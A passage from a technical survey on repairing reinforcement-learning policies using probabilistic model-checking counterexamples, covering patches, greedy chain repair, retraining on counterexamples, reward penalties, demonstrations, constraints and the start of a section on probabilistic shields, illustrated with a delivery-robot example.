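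The delivery robot's highest-ranked decision is "fast in s2", so the first entry in the patch is "slow in s2". This lowers the unsafe probability from 0.112 to 0.032. The bound is 0.05, so the procedure stops after one change. A stricter bound would take more entries:

| States where the patch makes the robot drive slowly | Unsafe probability |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0.112 |
| s2 | 0.032 |
| s2, s3 | 0.016 |
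| s2, s3, s1 | 0.010 |

Rebuilding the chain is much faster after a patch than after a change to the network. A patch leaves the network's other actions unchanged, so a builder that has stored them only needs to query the network in newly reachable states. In the 10×10 collision task, this would avoid most of the build time, which was almost 14 times the checking time.

The safest action may also keep the robot from reaching its goal. Suppose the robot could switch itself off in s2 and stay there safely until someone collected it. The procedure would choose this action, and the unsafe probability would fall to 0.012, but the robot would complete only 58.8% of its deliveries, compared with 96.8% under "slow in s2". After every patch, an engineer should therefore check both the safety bound and a minimum probability of reaching the goal. Driving slowly also takes longer, which matters when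 judging the finished repair.

### Repairing stochastic policies

A patch for a stochastic policy can change the action probabilities instead of fixing a single action. Shashank Pathak, Armando Tacchella and their co-authors developed this kind of repair for robots. In *Ensuring safety of policies learned by reinforcement* (2013), an iCub humanoid robot learned in a simulator to reach for objects near obstacles. Model-checking tools then identified potentially unsafe behaviour in the learned policy, and an automated procedure corrected the policy to limit the probability of a collision.

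In *Is verification a requisite for safe adaptive robots?*, Pathak, Metta and Tacchella (2014) kept the policy stochastic. Their reasons are that training on several objectives doesn't ensure safe behaviour everywhere, and that learning methods designed for safety produce deterministic policies, which they argue are less flexible or effective in practice. Randomness is useful when safety competes with another goal, such as speed, but safety alone doesn't require it, since some deterministic policy always attains the minimum probability of unsafe behaviour.

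Pathak, Luca Pulina and Tacchella (2017) turned the approach into a general method in *Verification and repair of control policies for safe reinforcement learning*. They compared types of repair on an artificially generated domain with adjustable parameters, and found their method more effective than comparable ones. An artificial domain allows a controlled comparison, but it provides limited evidence about which repair works best on a physical robot.

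A repaired policy may become unsafe again if people adjust it. In *Testing a learn-verify-repair approach for safe human-robot interaction*, Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella (2015) examined a robot that moves from a factory to a home, where its user tunes its behaviour. They tested whether the same check and repair could correct the strategies that made the policy unsafe.

### Greedy repair of a Markov chain

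The repair step in this workflow is a greedy method that Pathak and colleagues describe for Markov chains in general. It uses the danger values p(s) from the check and shifts probability away from dangerous next states. If P is the old chain and P̂ the new one, every changed state s has to satisfy

Σ P̂(s, s′) · p(s′) < Σ P(s, s′) · p(s′),

with both sums over all next states s′. The method checks the chain, makes such a shift, and checks again until the chain meets the bound or no shift is left.

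Pathak and colleagues prove that these shifts never raise the risk from any state. If a run takes one step in the new chain and then continues in the old one, the condition above ensures that its risk is no higher than before, whatever state it starts from. The same is true for any finite number of steps in the new chain, so a run that stays in the new chain forever can't have a higher risk either.

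The proof covers only chains that keep the same transitions, so a shift may reduce a probability but not to zero. The patch "slow in s2" removes the transition from s2 to the crash, which the definition doesn't allow. The argument still works for such a patch because the probability of a crash within any number of steps can't exceed the old danger value. An engineer can also patch several states at once if each new action is safer according to the old danger values. These values must cover every state the new actions can lead to, including states that the old chain lacks.

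Pathak and colleagues also prove that when no further shift is possible, the unsafe probability is as low as it can be for a chain with the same transitions. Deterministic patching has no such guarantee. On the frozen lake, for example, no single change lowers the risk, although an agent that always moved up would never fall into the water.

The order of repairs affects how many are needed. A change late in a path alters the danger values of earlier states and can undo the benefit of repairing them. Pathak and colleagues therefore search the most probable unsafe path for states they can repair, and prefer those near its end. On the robot's path through s3, they would change s3 first, which lowers the unsafe probability only to 0.096. The robot would then need a second change, in s2, whereas ranking by avoidable risk needs only one. For a policy that needs hundreds of changes, repairing from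 the end may still save work.

Their robot benchmark is a square grid with some "fatal" cells. The robot's strategy comes from reinforcement learning, and the target is a probability of at most 0.001 of ending in a fatal cell:

| Grid | States | Repairs per check | Before | After | Checking time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48×48 | 2,305 | 1 | 0.159 | 0.001 | 0.76 |
| 256×256 | 65,537 | 1 | 0.130 | 0.000 | 129 |
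| 512×512 | 262,145 | 1 | 0.168 | 0.101 | timeout |
| 512×512 | 262,145 | 20 | 0.168 | 0 | 145 |
| 1024×1024 | 1,048,577 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.104 | timeout |
| 1024×1024 | 1,048,577 | 100 | 0.105 | 0.036 | 378 |

Repairing the 48×48 grid took 77 steps and changed 621 transitions, or about eight per step, so each step probably changed a single state. If so, only about 3% of the states needed a change, which suggests that the risk was concentrated in a small part of the grid.

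Calculating the shifts took a few thousandths of a second, and almost all the time went into checking and choosing the next state. Making 20 or 100 repairs between checks therefore saved most of the running time on the two largest grids. A large batch can make the policy more cautious than the bound requires, and the method then has to return to an earlier version of the policy. On the largest grid, the batched run finished within the 2,700-second limit, but its final probability of 0.036 was still 36 times the target.

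### Shifts that a policy can carry out

A policy controls the probabilities of its actions but can't change the probabilities of their outcomes, so some repairs of the chain are impossible for it. In s2, both of the delivery robot's actions lead to s3 with probability 0.1. Since s3 is more dangerous than the goal, greedy repair of the bare chain could move almost all of this 0.1 to the goal. No policy could do the same, because that would require changing the robot or its environment, for example with better tyres or a drier floor.

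A policy can carry out a new distribution P̂(s, ·) only if some action probabilities π(a | s), which are at least 0 and sum to 1, satisfy

P̂(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Tr(s, a, s′)

for every next state s′. An engineer can test this with a small linear program for each state, or make the action probabilities the unknowns from the start. In s2, let q be the probability of driving fast. The unsafe probability is then

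0.012 + 0.4 · (0.2q + 0.1 · 0.5) = 0.032 + 0.08q,

which meets the bound of 0.05 if q is at most 0.225. The robot could still drive fast on about two of every nine visits to s2. The deterministic patch, with q = 0, is safer than the requirement demands.

In the grid benchmark, Pathak and colleagues treat each transition probability as independently adjustable, provided that the probabilities leaving each state sum to 1. This fits a robot if each action always moves it to a different neighbouring cell, because each transition probability is then the probability of choosing one action. If the robot can slip, changing the probability of one action changes several transition probabilities together.

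The policy's inputs can restrict the repair further. Without a sensor for the edge, the robot could not tell s2 from s3 and would need the same q in both. The unsafe probability would be 0.016 + 0.096q, and q could be at most about 0.35. This is higher than 0.225 because the robot would also drive more slowly in s3. Pathak and colleagues' method allows states to share parameters, but it cannot always repair such states one at a time, which makes the search harder.

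### Replacing an action everywhere

An engineer can also override an action in every state where the policy chooses it. Gross used COOL-MC's function for this in the bridge study to turn every minor repair into a major one. The change affected the 37 of 63 joint actions that include a minor repair on at least one bridge. The override raised the probability of exhausting the budget from 1.17 · 10⁻⁶ to 2.20 · 10⁻⁵, about 19 times as high but still only 1 in 45,000.

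Gross describes this as a stress test, and it isn't evidence that the policy can afford to double its spending on minor repairs. After the replacement, the policy's most common choice costs 6 units instead of 4, so the budget of 10 no longer covers it twice in a row. The simulator probably replaces unaffordable choices with "do nothing", so the modified policy may keep money in the budget by skipping maintenance. Computing the failure probability for the same replacement would show whether the bridges become less safe.

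In another test, Gross changed every full bridge replacement to a major repair, and the failure probability stayed at 3.55%. He concludes that full replacements can be dropped without reducing safety. This holds for the policy he tested, but may not hold for a better one, because the tested policy may rarely use replacements where they would prevent a failure.

An action can be replaced everywhere or only in the states of a counterexample. If the delivery robot replaces "fast" with "slow" everywhere, its unsafe probability falls to 0.010, but it also drives slowly on dry floor, where the avoidable risk is only 0.006. Replacing "fast" only in s2 meets the bound and leaves its other decisions unchanged.

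A global replacement can also make a policy less safe because it ignores the danger values in each state. However, unlike a list of states, it applies in states that the model leaves out. A rule such as "drive slowly whenever the floor is wet" is a compromise. It covers s2 and s3, gives an unsafe probability of 0.016, and would apply to any other wet stretch of floor.

### Asking a language model for alternatives

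*Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) uses a language model to suggest a safer action instead of computing the safest one. The method builds and checks the induced chain, then extracts every decision that can lead to a violation in the next step. For each decision, the language model receives a description of the environment, the state and the chosen action, and is asked what went wrong. It returns an explanation and an alternative action. COOL-MC then rebuilds the chain with the alternatives and checks it again.

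The test environment was a cleaning robot with nine actions and a limited battery. Gross and Spieker kept the environment private beforehand so that it could not be in the language model's training data. They used GPT-4 Turbo and described the environment either in ordinary English or in PRISM code. For comparison, they also tried the policy's own second choice in each state:

| Unsafe event | Trained policy | English prompt | PRISM prompt | Second choice |
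| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battery runs out | 0.603 | 0.406 | 0.422 | 0.660 |
| Wrong charging | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Wrong room change | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Wrong idling | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.000 |

Two of these repairs made the policy less safe. The second choice raised the probability of an empty battery, and the suggestions from the PRISM prompt more than doubled the probability of idling at the wrong time. Both repairs might have looked sensible in each state, and only the second check showed that they were harmful.

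With the English prompt, the language model did better than the second choice only for the battery, where the probability was still high at 0.406. A more specific description of the environment lowered it to 0.265, so much of the result depended on the wording. Gross and Spieker also reviewed 44 explanations for the battery and judged about three quarters of them correct, though they acknowledge that this judgement may be subjective. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and a current one might well make better suggestions.

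When the environment model is available, a language model has little advantage in choosing the action. With nine actions, the engineer can compute the danger of each one from the formula for avoidable risk and pick the least dangerous. The language model's explanation is more useful, for example when someone has to approve the patch, but it needs checking because a quarter of the reviewed explanations were wrong.

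The method also considers only the last decision before a violation, although the cause may come earlier, as in the mer protocol. Ranking by avoidable risk covers every decision in the chain.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) describes a later method in which a language model writes the weights of a small policy network as numbers and edits them if Storm finds a violation. In one task, a taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel. All six runs produced a policy that met this requirement with probability 1.

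One of these runs shows the risk of editing weights. The language model's original network already met the requirement, but its choices were optimal in only 37.9% of states, so the language model edited the weights to correct the others. This raised the share of optimal choices to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell from 1 to 0, because the remaining mistakes included decisions that the taxi could not avoid. After feedback from Storm, one more edit restored the probability to 1. A patch can't cause this damage, because it leaves the network's action unchanged in every state it doesn't list. Gross suggests that the same approach could repair networks trained by reinforcement learning, but the experiments cover only networks that a language model wrote.

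### Many similar states

The main advantage of a patch is that the engineer knows its exact effect in the model before deployment. A patch is also easy to review and to undo, because each entry names one state and one action.

The table's main weakness is that it corrects only the states it lists. Suppose the robot's model divided the wet floor into 500 positions instead of one. Slowing the robot at one position would not correct the other 499, even if the network made the same mistake at all of them. A table of 500 entries is easy to store but takes much longer to review than a single entry, and it still doesn't cover wet positions missing from the model.

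Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, describe this problem for policies that choose an action by adding up scores from decision trees. The simplest repair adds one "penalty tree" for each bad decision. This tree applies to exactly one state, where it lowers the bad action's score enough that the policy chooses another action. The repair is guaranteed to work, but the policy grows with each correction, and the correction doesn't extend to similar states.

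Their preferred repair changes the scores in the existing trees as little as possible while ensuring that the policy no longer chooses any listed bad action. The changes also affect other states that share those scores, so a correction can extend to similar mistakes. In tests on 13 kinds of planning problem, repeated rounds of this repair made the policies safer in nearly all cases, usually without making them reach the goal less often. It also did much better than a baseline whose corrections didn't generalise. However, the repair can change decisions that weren't listed, so each round has to search for new faults and keep the earlier ones on the list.

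Cascioli and colleagues, who don't use probabilities, define a fault as a decision that can take the system from a state where it could stay safe with certainty to one where it can't. By this definition the delivery robot has no faults, because even the slow policy can crash from s1, s2 and s3. They note that their repairs would also work with a risk bound above zero, but finding the faults would be harder. Ranking decisions by avoidable risk is one way to choose which to repair.

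A patch can also send the system into states that nobody has checked. If driving slowly in s2 led the robot into a corridor it had never used, the network would choose every action there, possibly badly. Rebuilding the chain adds the corridor, so the new result includes its risk. The engineer has to do this separately for each requirement.

In Gross's taxi experiments, all six policies written for two jobs completed both with probability 1. When Gross checked them on three jobs, four still succeeded with probability 1 and the other two with probability 0. The two failing policies made their mistakes in states after the second job, where the original check had stopped. If a patched system will keep running after its first goal, the model used for the check should continue past that goal too. A patch offers no protection in states outside the model, and neither does a shield (a run-time filter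 for risky actions) that computes risk from the same model.

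## Retraining the policy on counterexamples

A patch corrects only the states it lists, whereas retraining changes the network's weights, so a correction learned in one state can carry over to others with similar inputs. Suppose further training on crashes from s2 teaches the delivery robot to drive slowly whenever the floor is wet. The retraining also corrects s3, which isn't in the smallest counterexample for the bound of 0.05. The unsafe probability falls to 0.016, compared with 0.032 for the patch in s2.

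Retraining doesn't guarantee this result. The network could also learn to drive slowly everywhere (0.010), or only on wet floor away from the edge (0.032). The engineer has to rebuild the chain to find out which behavior the network learned.

A counterexample can supply start states, a small simulator, penalties, corrected demonstrations or constraints, and many methods combine several of these. The right choice depends on why the policy makes the unsafe decision: training may have covered the state too little, or the unsafe action may earn more reward.

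### Start states

In 1,000 ordinary deliveries, the robot reaches s3 only about 40 times. If half of 1,000 training episodes start in s3 instead, the robot visits s3 about 520 times. An engineer can take such start states from a critical subsystem if the simulator can start in any state.

A search can find useful start states without an environment model. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a search for one run that solves the task, backtracking whenever the search reaches an unsafe state. The states it backtracks to, called boundary states, are dangerous because some continuations from them fail, though at least one succeeds. The study uses these states to test agents that play Super Mario Bros.

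Much of this testing research does not go on to retrain the policy. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses a genetic algorithm to find failing episodes and leaves retraining on them to future work. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) finds failures efficiently and studies their patterns, but retraining isn't among its listed contributions.

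More visits to a state don't help if the reward favors the wrong action there. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per minute and C points per crash, without discounting. In s2, driving slowly takes 2 minutes longer and lowers the probability of a crash by 0.2, so it is better only if 0.2 · C > 2, which means C > 10. With C = 4, training from s2 would only reinforce driving fast.

### A small simulator

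Ji and Filieri turn each counterexample into a small simulator, where the agent practises between periods of exploring the real environment. The agent starts with no knowledge of the environment and discovers unsafe states only by entering them. The method therefore guides learning from the start and doesn't repair a finished policy. It repeats these steps:

1. Let the agent explore online and record its runs.
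2. Interrupt the exploration if the runs suggest that the unsafe probability is above λ.
3. Update a finite model of the environment from all recorded runs.
4. Generate several counterexamples from the model.
5. Let the agent practise offline in each counterexample, with a penalty for reaching an unsafe state, and then return to step 1.

A rover's position can take infinitely many values, so Ji and Filieri build a finite model by dividing the state space into boxes, each covering a range of values for every state variable. They label the whole space safe at first, then split a box labelled safe when the agent enters an unsafe state in it. Every unsafe state the agent has visited must lie in a box labelled unsafe, but up to 5% of the visited safe states (15% in one environment) may lie there too. The method searches for the smallest set of unsafe boxes that meets these conditions.

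The method also estimates the transition probabilities from the recorded runs, using the frequencies of moves between boxes. To keep the model small, it merges neighbouring boxes if they have the same label and if each action has nearly the same probabilities of leading to safe and unsafe states from each box. This reduces one grid from 3,200 states to 30. Boxes tend to stay small near unsafe states, where detail matters most.

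A narrow safe passage between two hazards can still lie inside an unsafe box. If the best route uses this passage, the offline training may discourage the agent from exploring it but never rules it out.

After each online episode, a Bayesian test updates a probability distribution over the agent's true failure rate. Offline training starts if the odds that this rate exceeds λ are above a set threshold, which is 1 in the main experiments. The test needs at least 50 episodes. With a uniform prior and λ = 0.2, 10 failures in 50 episodes would be just enough to trigger offline training. The test restarts after each offline phase because the agent's behaviour should have changed.

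The agent practices on simulated runs inside the counterexample, each starting in the initial state. The counterexample fixes the action in each box, and the simulator draws the next box from the counterexample's transition probabilities. The simulator then looks up a recorded transition between these two boxes, so the agent learns from real states instead of whole boxes. If no such transition exists, the simulator discards the run, which limits the harm from boxes wrongly counted as unsafe.

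The agent learns from these runs with the usual Q-learning update,

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [R + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)],

where α is the learning rate, R the reward and γ the discount factor. A run ends at an unsafe state, so the bracket there contains only the penalty. For example, suppose the robot's Q-values in s2 are 0.7 for "fast" and 0.6 for "slow". With α = 0.1 and a penalty of −1, a single simulated crash lowers the value of "fast" to 0.9 · 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.53, and the robot now prefers "slow". Through the last term of the update, penalties also lower the values of earlier actions that led to the crash.

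The simulator is designed to exaggerate the danger. According to Ji and Filieri, every run inside a counterexample eventually reaches an unsafe state unless the simulator discards the run. For the robot, "fast in s2" would always lead to a crash in the simulator, although the real probability of a crash is 0.2. The agent quickly learns to avoid the action, and later exploration can correct the exaggerated value.

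Ji and Filieri compared their method with ordinary Q-learning in the two discrete environments and with DQN, its neural-network version, in the two continuous ones. In the discrete environments they also tested LCRL, a method that adjusts the reward during training to encourage runs that satisfy a logical requirement. The safe rate is the share of exploration that avoids a violation:

| Environment | λ | Safe rate: standard | LCRL | Counterexamples | Reward: standard | Counterexamples |
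| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiscreteGrid | 0.2 | 0.299 | 0.387 | 0.572 | 0.924 | 0.99 |
| FrozenLake8x8 | 0.35 | 0.339 | 0.401 | 0.443 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| HybridGrid | 0.2 | 0.548 | – | 0.687 | 0.753 | 0.78 |
| MarsRover | 0.2 | 0.681 | – | 0.775 | 0.947 | 0.86 |

The safe rate rose in all four environments, and the reward fell only in MarsRover. The abstract reports 40.3% fewer violations on average than with standard learning, but 40.3% is the average relative increase in the safe rate. Violations fell by about 29% across the four environments. In DiscreteGrid, for example, the safe rate nearly doubled, while the violation rate fell by 39%, from 0.701 to 0.428.

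All the safe rates in the table are below 1 − λ, but the final policies may still have been safe, because the rates accumulate over exploration, including early failures and random actions that a finished policy wouldn't take. In DiscreteGrid, the agent needed no more offline training after the first 1,000 episodes. Ji and Filieri don't report a model check of the final policies, so the unsafe probabilities of those policies are unknown.

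The size of the penalty made little difference to the results on the frozen lake. With penalties from 0.1 to 1 and different amounts of practice, the safe rate stayed between 40% and 46%. It was lower, between 37% and 40%, when the trigger required odds of 10.

Ji and Filieri also show that the method eventually converges to a maximum-reward policy that meets the safety requirement, if one exists. The delivery robot with C = 4 has no such policy, because driving fast everywhere earns the highest expected reward but violates the bound. Practice in the simulator would lower the value of "fast", and further exploration would raise it again. Ji and Filieri expect such oscillations, and write that the agent would still converge to the unsafe policy in the long run. To prevent this, the engineer has to change the reward.

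### Penalties in the reward

For the robot, the best decisions depend on the cost of a crash:

| Cost of a crash (C) | Best decisions | Unsafe probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| below 5 | fast everywhere | 0.112 |
| 5 to 10 | slow in s3 only | 0.096 |
| 10 to 200 | slow on wet floor, fast on dry | 0.016 |
| above 200 | slow everywhere | 0.010 |

Any penalty above 10 gives a policy within the bound of 0.05, but a penalty above 200 also slows the robot on dry floor, where slowing down adds little safety. In a larger model, the thresholds are harder to calculate, and the reward function may have many terms to adjust.

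Zhou and Li use counterexamples to learn the reward function. They build on apprenticeship learning, in which an agent has an expert's demonstrations but no reward function. The method treats the reward of a state as a weighted sum of known features, such as closeness to certain landmarks, and searches for weights under which the expert scores higher than the policies found so far. It then computes the best policy for these weights and repeats the search.

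An agent that sees only safe demonstrations doesn't learn that unsafe states are bad. In the grid example from the first section, the expert's policy enters an unsafe cell with probability 24.6%, but the agent received only successful runs, so it learned a reward that didn't distinguish unsafe cells from ordinary ones.

Zhou and Li add the failing paths from each counterexample as bad demonstrations. Let μ be the expected total of each feature, with later steps discounted. They compute it for the expert (μ_E), for safe policies found so far (μ_π and μ_π′), and for the paths of each counterexample (μ_cex). They then choose the weights ω that maximise the smallest value of

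ω · [k · (μ_E − μ_π) + (1 − k) · (μ_π′ − μ_cex)].

The part multiplied by k makes the expert score higher than the learned policies, and the other part makes safe policies score higher than the failures. With k = 1, the method is ordinary apprenticeship learning. The algorithm adjusts k as follows:

1. Start with a safe policy, such as the safest one possible, and set k to 1 and its lower limit to 0.
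2. Learn a policy and check it with PRISM.
3. If it is unsafe, add a counterexample and move k halfway towards its lower limit.
4. If it is safe, store it, raise the lower limit to the current k, and reset k to 1.
5. Stop when a safe policy is close enough to the expert, or when k almost equals its lower limit and the policy is still unsafe. In the second case, return the stored policy closest to the expert.

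The final policy always meets the bound in the model and is at least as close to the expert as the starting policy. At worst, the algorithm returns the starting policy. In the grid example, the final policy also met a much stricter bound of 5%, with an unsafe probability of 4.2%. On a grid with 4,096 states, one round took about 57 seconds.

Two control tasks show how the bound affects performance. In cart-pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps, and a state is unsafe if the pole leans too far while the cart is off-centre. In mountain-car, a car has to build up speed in a valley to reach a hilltop within 66 steps, with speed limits near both edges:

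| Task | Bound | Unsafe probability | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cart-pole (more steps are better) | none | 49.1% | 165 |
| | 25% | 9.3% | 136 |
| | 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| | 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| | safest policy | 0% | 8 |
| mountain-car (fewer steps are better) | none | 69.2% | 54 |
| | 50% | 47.2% | 55 |
| | 30% | 18.9% | 64 |
| | 20% | 4.9% | never arrives |
| | safest policy | 0% | never arrives |

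Moderate bounds reduced performance only slightly, but with a bound of 20% the car never reached the hilltop. The safest cart-pole policy lets the pole fall before the cart has moved far from the centre. Zhou and Li measured the average steps in the original environments but calculated the unsafe probabilities in models built from sampled data, so the guarantee covers only those models.

A large crash penalty C can make the delivery robot give up too. Suppose the robot loses 20 points for switching itself off in s2, the option from the previous section. If it drives slowly on the wet floor instead, it loses 3.3 points for the expected time plus 0.01 · C for the remaining crash risk. Once C exceeds 1,670, it loses fewer points by switching off. It would then complete only 59.4% of its deliveries, so the requirement must also include a minimum probability of reaching the goal here.

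### Corrected demonstrations

A corrected demonstration gives the network the action it should have chosen. When an environment model is available, the entries of a patch, such as "slow in s2", can serve as demonstrations. The network then learns from the right action instead of having to discover it by trial and error.

Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, apply this idea to agents that can't observe the full state. They use a recurrent network, which can remember earlier inputs. Their procedure has five steps:

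1. Solve the task as if the agent could see the full state, and train the network on runs of this solution.
2. Extract a table from the network that gives a probability for each action after each observation.
3. Build the induced chain for this table and check it.
4. If the requirement fails, find the critical decisions and improve their action probabilities with a linear program.
5. Generate new runs from critical states with the improved table, retrain the network on them, and return to step 2.

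A state is critical if its probability of violating the requirement is above a chosen threshold, and a decision is critical if it can lead to such a state in one step. Unlike the path sets and subsystems in earlier sections, critical decisions can remain even when the policy satisfies the bound.

The linear program improves all states with the same observation together. It uses the current values of the next states to maximize the lowest value among the states that share the observation. Suppose the delivery robot can't detect the edge, so it must act the same way in s2 and s3. With "fast", its probabilities of reaching the goal are 0.75 from s2 and 0.5 from s3. With "slow", they are 0.95 and 0.9. The program picks "slow" because it raises the lower value from 0.5 to 0.9. This local change doesn't guarantee an improvement in the whole model, so the next check is essential.

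Carr and colleagues compared their method with PRISM-POMDP, a tool that solves such problems by approximating what the agent believes about the hidden state. In the navigation task, an agent has to reach a target without hitting fixed or moving obstacles. They ran ten rounds for each problem:

| Grid | States | Success probability | Time (s) | PRISM-POMDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3×3 | 333 | 0.74 | 14 | 0.84 in 74 s |
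| 4×4 | 1,088 | 0.82 | 23 | 0.93 in 1,035 s |
| 4×4, with 8 memory states | 53,477 | 0.92 | 85 | – |
| 10×10 | 49,060 | 0.79 | 823 | out of memory |
| 30×30 | 4,045,840 | 0.95 | 25,191 | out of memory |

The method was faster and handled much larger problems, though on the small grids its policies were worse unless they had extra memory. On a 6×6 grid, the number of critical states fell as the success probability rose. This is consistent with the corrections working, but Carr and colleagues don't compare them with retraining on runs from randomly chosen states, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the counterexamples.

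The guarantee covers the extracted table, not the network. Carr and colleagues note that the network can give different outputs for the same input. An engineer relying on the guarantee should therefore deploy the table, or extract and check a new one after any further training.

In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) obtain demonstrations without an environment model. They start with one run that solves the task and use a genetic algorithm to produce many varied successful runs. To test a policy, they replay actions that lead to a boundary state and then let the policy take over, with a 1% chance of a random action at each step.

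If a test fails, the method collects the parts of the successful runs that pass near the failing state and uses them as demonstrations. Retraining mixes these with the policy's own recent runs, and the share of demonstrations rises gradually from zero to a chosen level, such as one half, so that the training data doesn't suddenly become very different from what the network learned on before.

Tappler and colleagues repaired agents for the third and fourth levels of Super Mario Bros. and compared them with agents that trained for longer, using a similar amount of simulated play. In the third level, longer training didn't make the agent safer, while the first repair brought test failures close to zero. In the fourth level, the first repair caused new failures. The second repair fixed most of them, leaving only one test that still failed, in three of the five training runs.

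They also repaired an agent in a grid world with lava. According to the text, its test failure rate fell from 0.16 to 0.0062, but the accompanying chart goes up only to 0.03. The starting rate may therefore have been 0.016, which would make the improvement much smaller, though still substantial.

### Constraints

Enough extra reward, for example from saving time, can outweigh a penalty. Under a constraint, the policy must be safe in certain situations, and training maximises reward only among policies that meet this requirement.

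Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, propose a repair of this kind for systems without randomness. Their counterexample is an initial state from which the policy eventually reaches an unsafe state. They give each state a safety score that is at least 0 if the state is safe and negative otherwise, and define V(s) as the lowest score on the run from s. The repair should

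maximise the expected reward, subject to V(s) ≥ 0 for every counterexample s found so far.

Checking V exactly requires simulating a whole run for every candidate set of weights. The gradients also pass through the network once per step and can become extremely large. Boetius and Leue therefore train a second network, a safety critic, to predict V. The critic can be wrong, so the method alternates between correcting the critic on known counterexamples and updating the policy until no counterexample is left.

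This avoids many simulations, but Boetius and Leue leave experiments to future work, so there is no evidence yet of how well it performs. The definition also doesn't fit the delivery robot, which has one initial state and can crash under every policy. A probabilistic version could require p(s0) ≤ λ and train the critic on the exact danger values from the model checker.

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) uses counterexamples to refine the network's input. It divides a continuous state space into boxes and gives the network the box instead of the exact state, so the policy takes one action throughout each box. After training, a model checker tests the required properties and returns the boxes where a property fails. *Trainify* splits these boxes and resumes training. For example, a box with positions from −1.0 to −0.8 and speeds from −0.5 to −0.3 becomes four smaller boxes, for which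 the network can learn different actions.

Ji and Filieri also use boxes, but only for the model checker, while their agent acts on exact states. In *Trainify*, the boxes are part of the policy, which makes the check simpler and more reliable. Jin and colleagues report that, on six standard control tasks, their systems were easier to verify than systems trained in the usual way and earned similar or higher rewards. *Trainify* requires known, deterministic dynamics, so it doesn't provide the probability of a crash when an action's outcome is random.

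### Failing runs without their probabilities

Boetius and Leue, Tappler and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues use failing states or runs as counterexamples. Unlike probabilistic counterexamples, these don't show whether the total probability of failure exceeds a bound.

Briti Gangopadhyay and Pallab Dasgupta took a similar approach in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (2021). They search for failing runs by varying uncertain parameters of the environment, using Bayesian optimisation to choose which values to try next. They then use gradient updates to change the policy selectively around the points of failure.

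The main advantage of testing-based methods is that they don't need a complete model of the environment. In the Super Mario Bros. experiments, the network received stacks of four 84-by-84-pixel images. No program could build a Markov chain with a state for every possible stack, but a simulator can still run the game and record failures.

The drawback is that the engineer no longer knows which failures matter most or when to stop. About 11% of the delivery robot's crashes happen on dry floor, and the robot crashes on 1% of its visits there even when it drives slowly. A method that tried to remove every failing run would therefore never finish, even though the robot can meet the bound by slowing down only on wet floor.

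Test failure rates are also easy to misread. Tappler and colleagues start each test near a boundary state, so their failure rates don't reflect how often the agent gets into such situations. To estimate the unsafe probability, an engineer can simulate complete runs from the initial state, as in statistical model checking.

### Forgetting and overfitting

Because all states share the network's weights, correcting one decision can undo another. Suppose a robot drives slowly near the edge and fast everywhere else, which gives an unsafe probability of 0.096. Retraining corrects its decision in s2, but the robot no longer slows down in s3. The unsafe probability still falls to 0.032, which meets the bound of 0.05, so checking only the bound would not reveal the new error in s3. If the robot had still slowed down there, the probability would have been 0.016.

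In the fourth level of Super Mario Bros., the first repair corrected most of the original failures but made the agent less safe overall. For the second repair, Tappler and colleagues' method keeps the old failing states on its list and adds the new ones.

Boetius and Leue describe how updating a safety critic for the new policy can also make it forget the old policy's failures. The next policy update could then return to the old weights, and the process could repeat forever. They suggest keeping earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data.

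An engineer with an environment model can find forgotten skills by comparing each state's danger value, p(s), before and after retraining. The new policy is less safe from any state where p(s) has risen. The comparison should include states that appear in only one of the two chains. If a few states have become worse, the old policy's decisions in those states can serve as demonstrations in the next round.

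Another problem is overfitting, in which the policy learns to handle the situations in the counterexamples but not the rest of the task. In the third level of Super Mario Bros., the first repair nearly eliminated the test failures, yet the agent earned little reward because it now failed at a point that the tests didn't cover. Tappler and colleagues added demonstrations near that point and trained more intensively, which raised the reward and kept test failures low.

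A simulator built from a single counterexample carries the same risk. In the robot's smallest counterexample, every run goes through s2 and ends in a crash, so a network that practised only there could learn to drive slowly on any floor. Ji and Filieri reduce this risk by generating several counterexamples and returning to normal exploration between offline phases. When retraining a finished policy, the engineer can mix ordinary runs from the initial state into the training data.

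If retraining corrects most of the decisions but leaves a few wrong, patching those may be safer than another round of training. Suppose the bound is 0.015 and the retrained robot drives slowly only on wet floor, with an unsafe probability of 0.016. Adding "slow in s1" as a patch lowers this probability to 0.010 without any risk of undoing what the network has learned.

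## Blocking risky actions while the policy runs

A patch prescribes one action for each state it lists. A shield computes which actions are too risky in a state, blocks them while the policy runs, and lets the network choose among the rest. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) brought this idea to reinforcement learning for requirements without probabilities. Its shield blocks every action after which safety is no longer guaranteed. This would leave the delivery robot with no action in s1, because driving fast and driving slowly can both end in a crash there. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues therefore compare the risks of the available actions.

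### The threshold rule

Their shield takes four steps, written here for a general MDP:

1. Compute the minimum unsafe probability p_min(s) for every state s.
2. For every action a available in s, compute r(s, a) = Σ Tr(s, a, s′) · p_min(s′), the lowest unsafe probability that is still attainable after taking a.
3. Find the lowest of these values in each state, r*(s).
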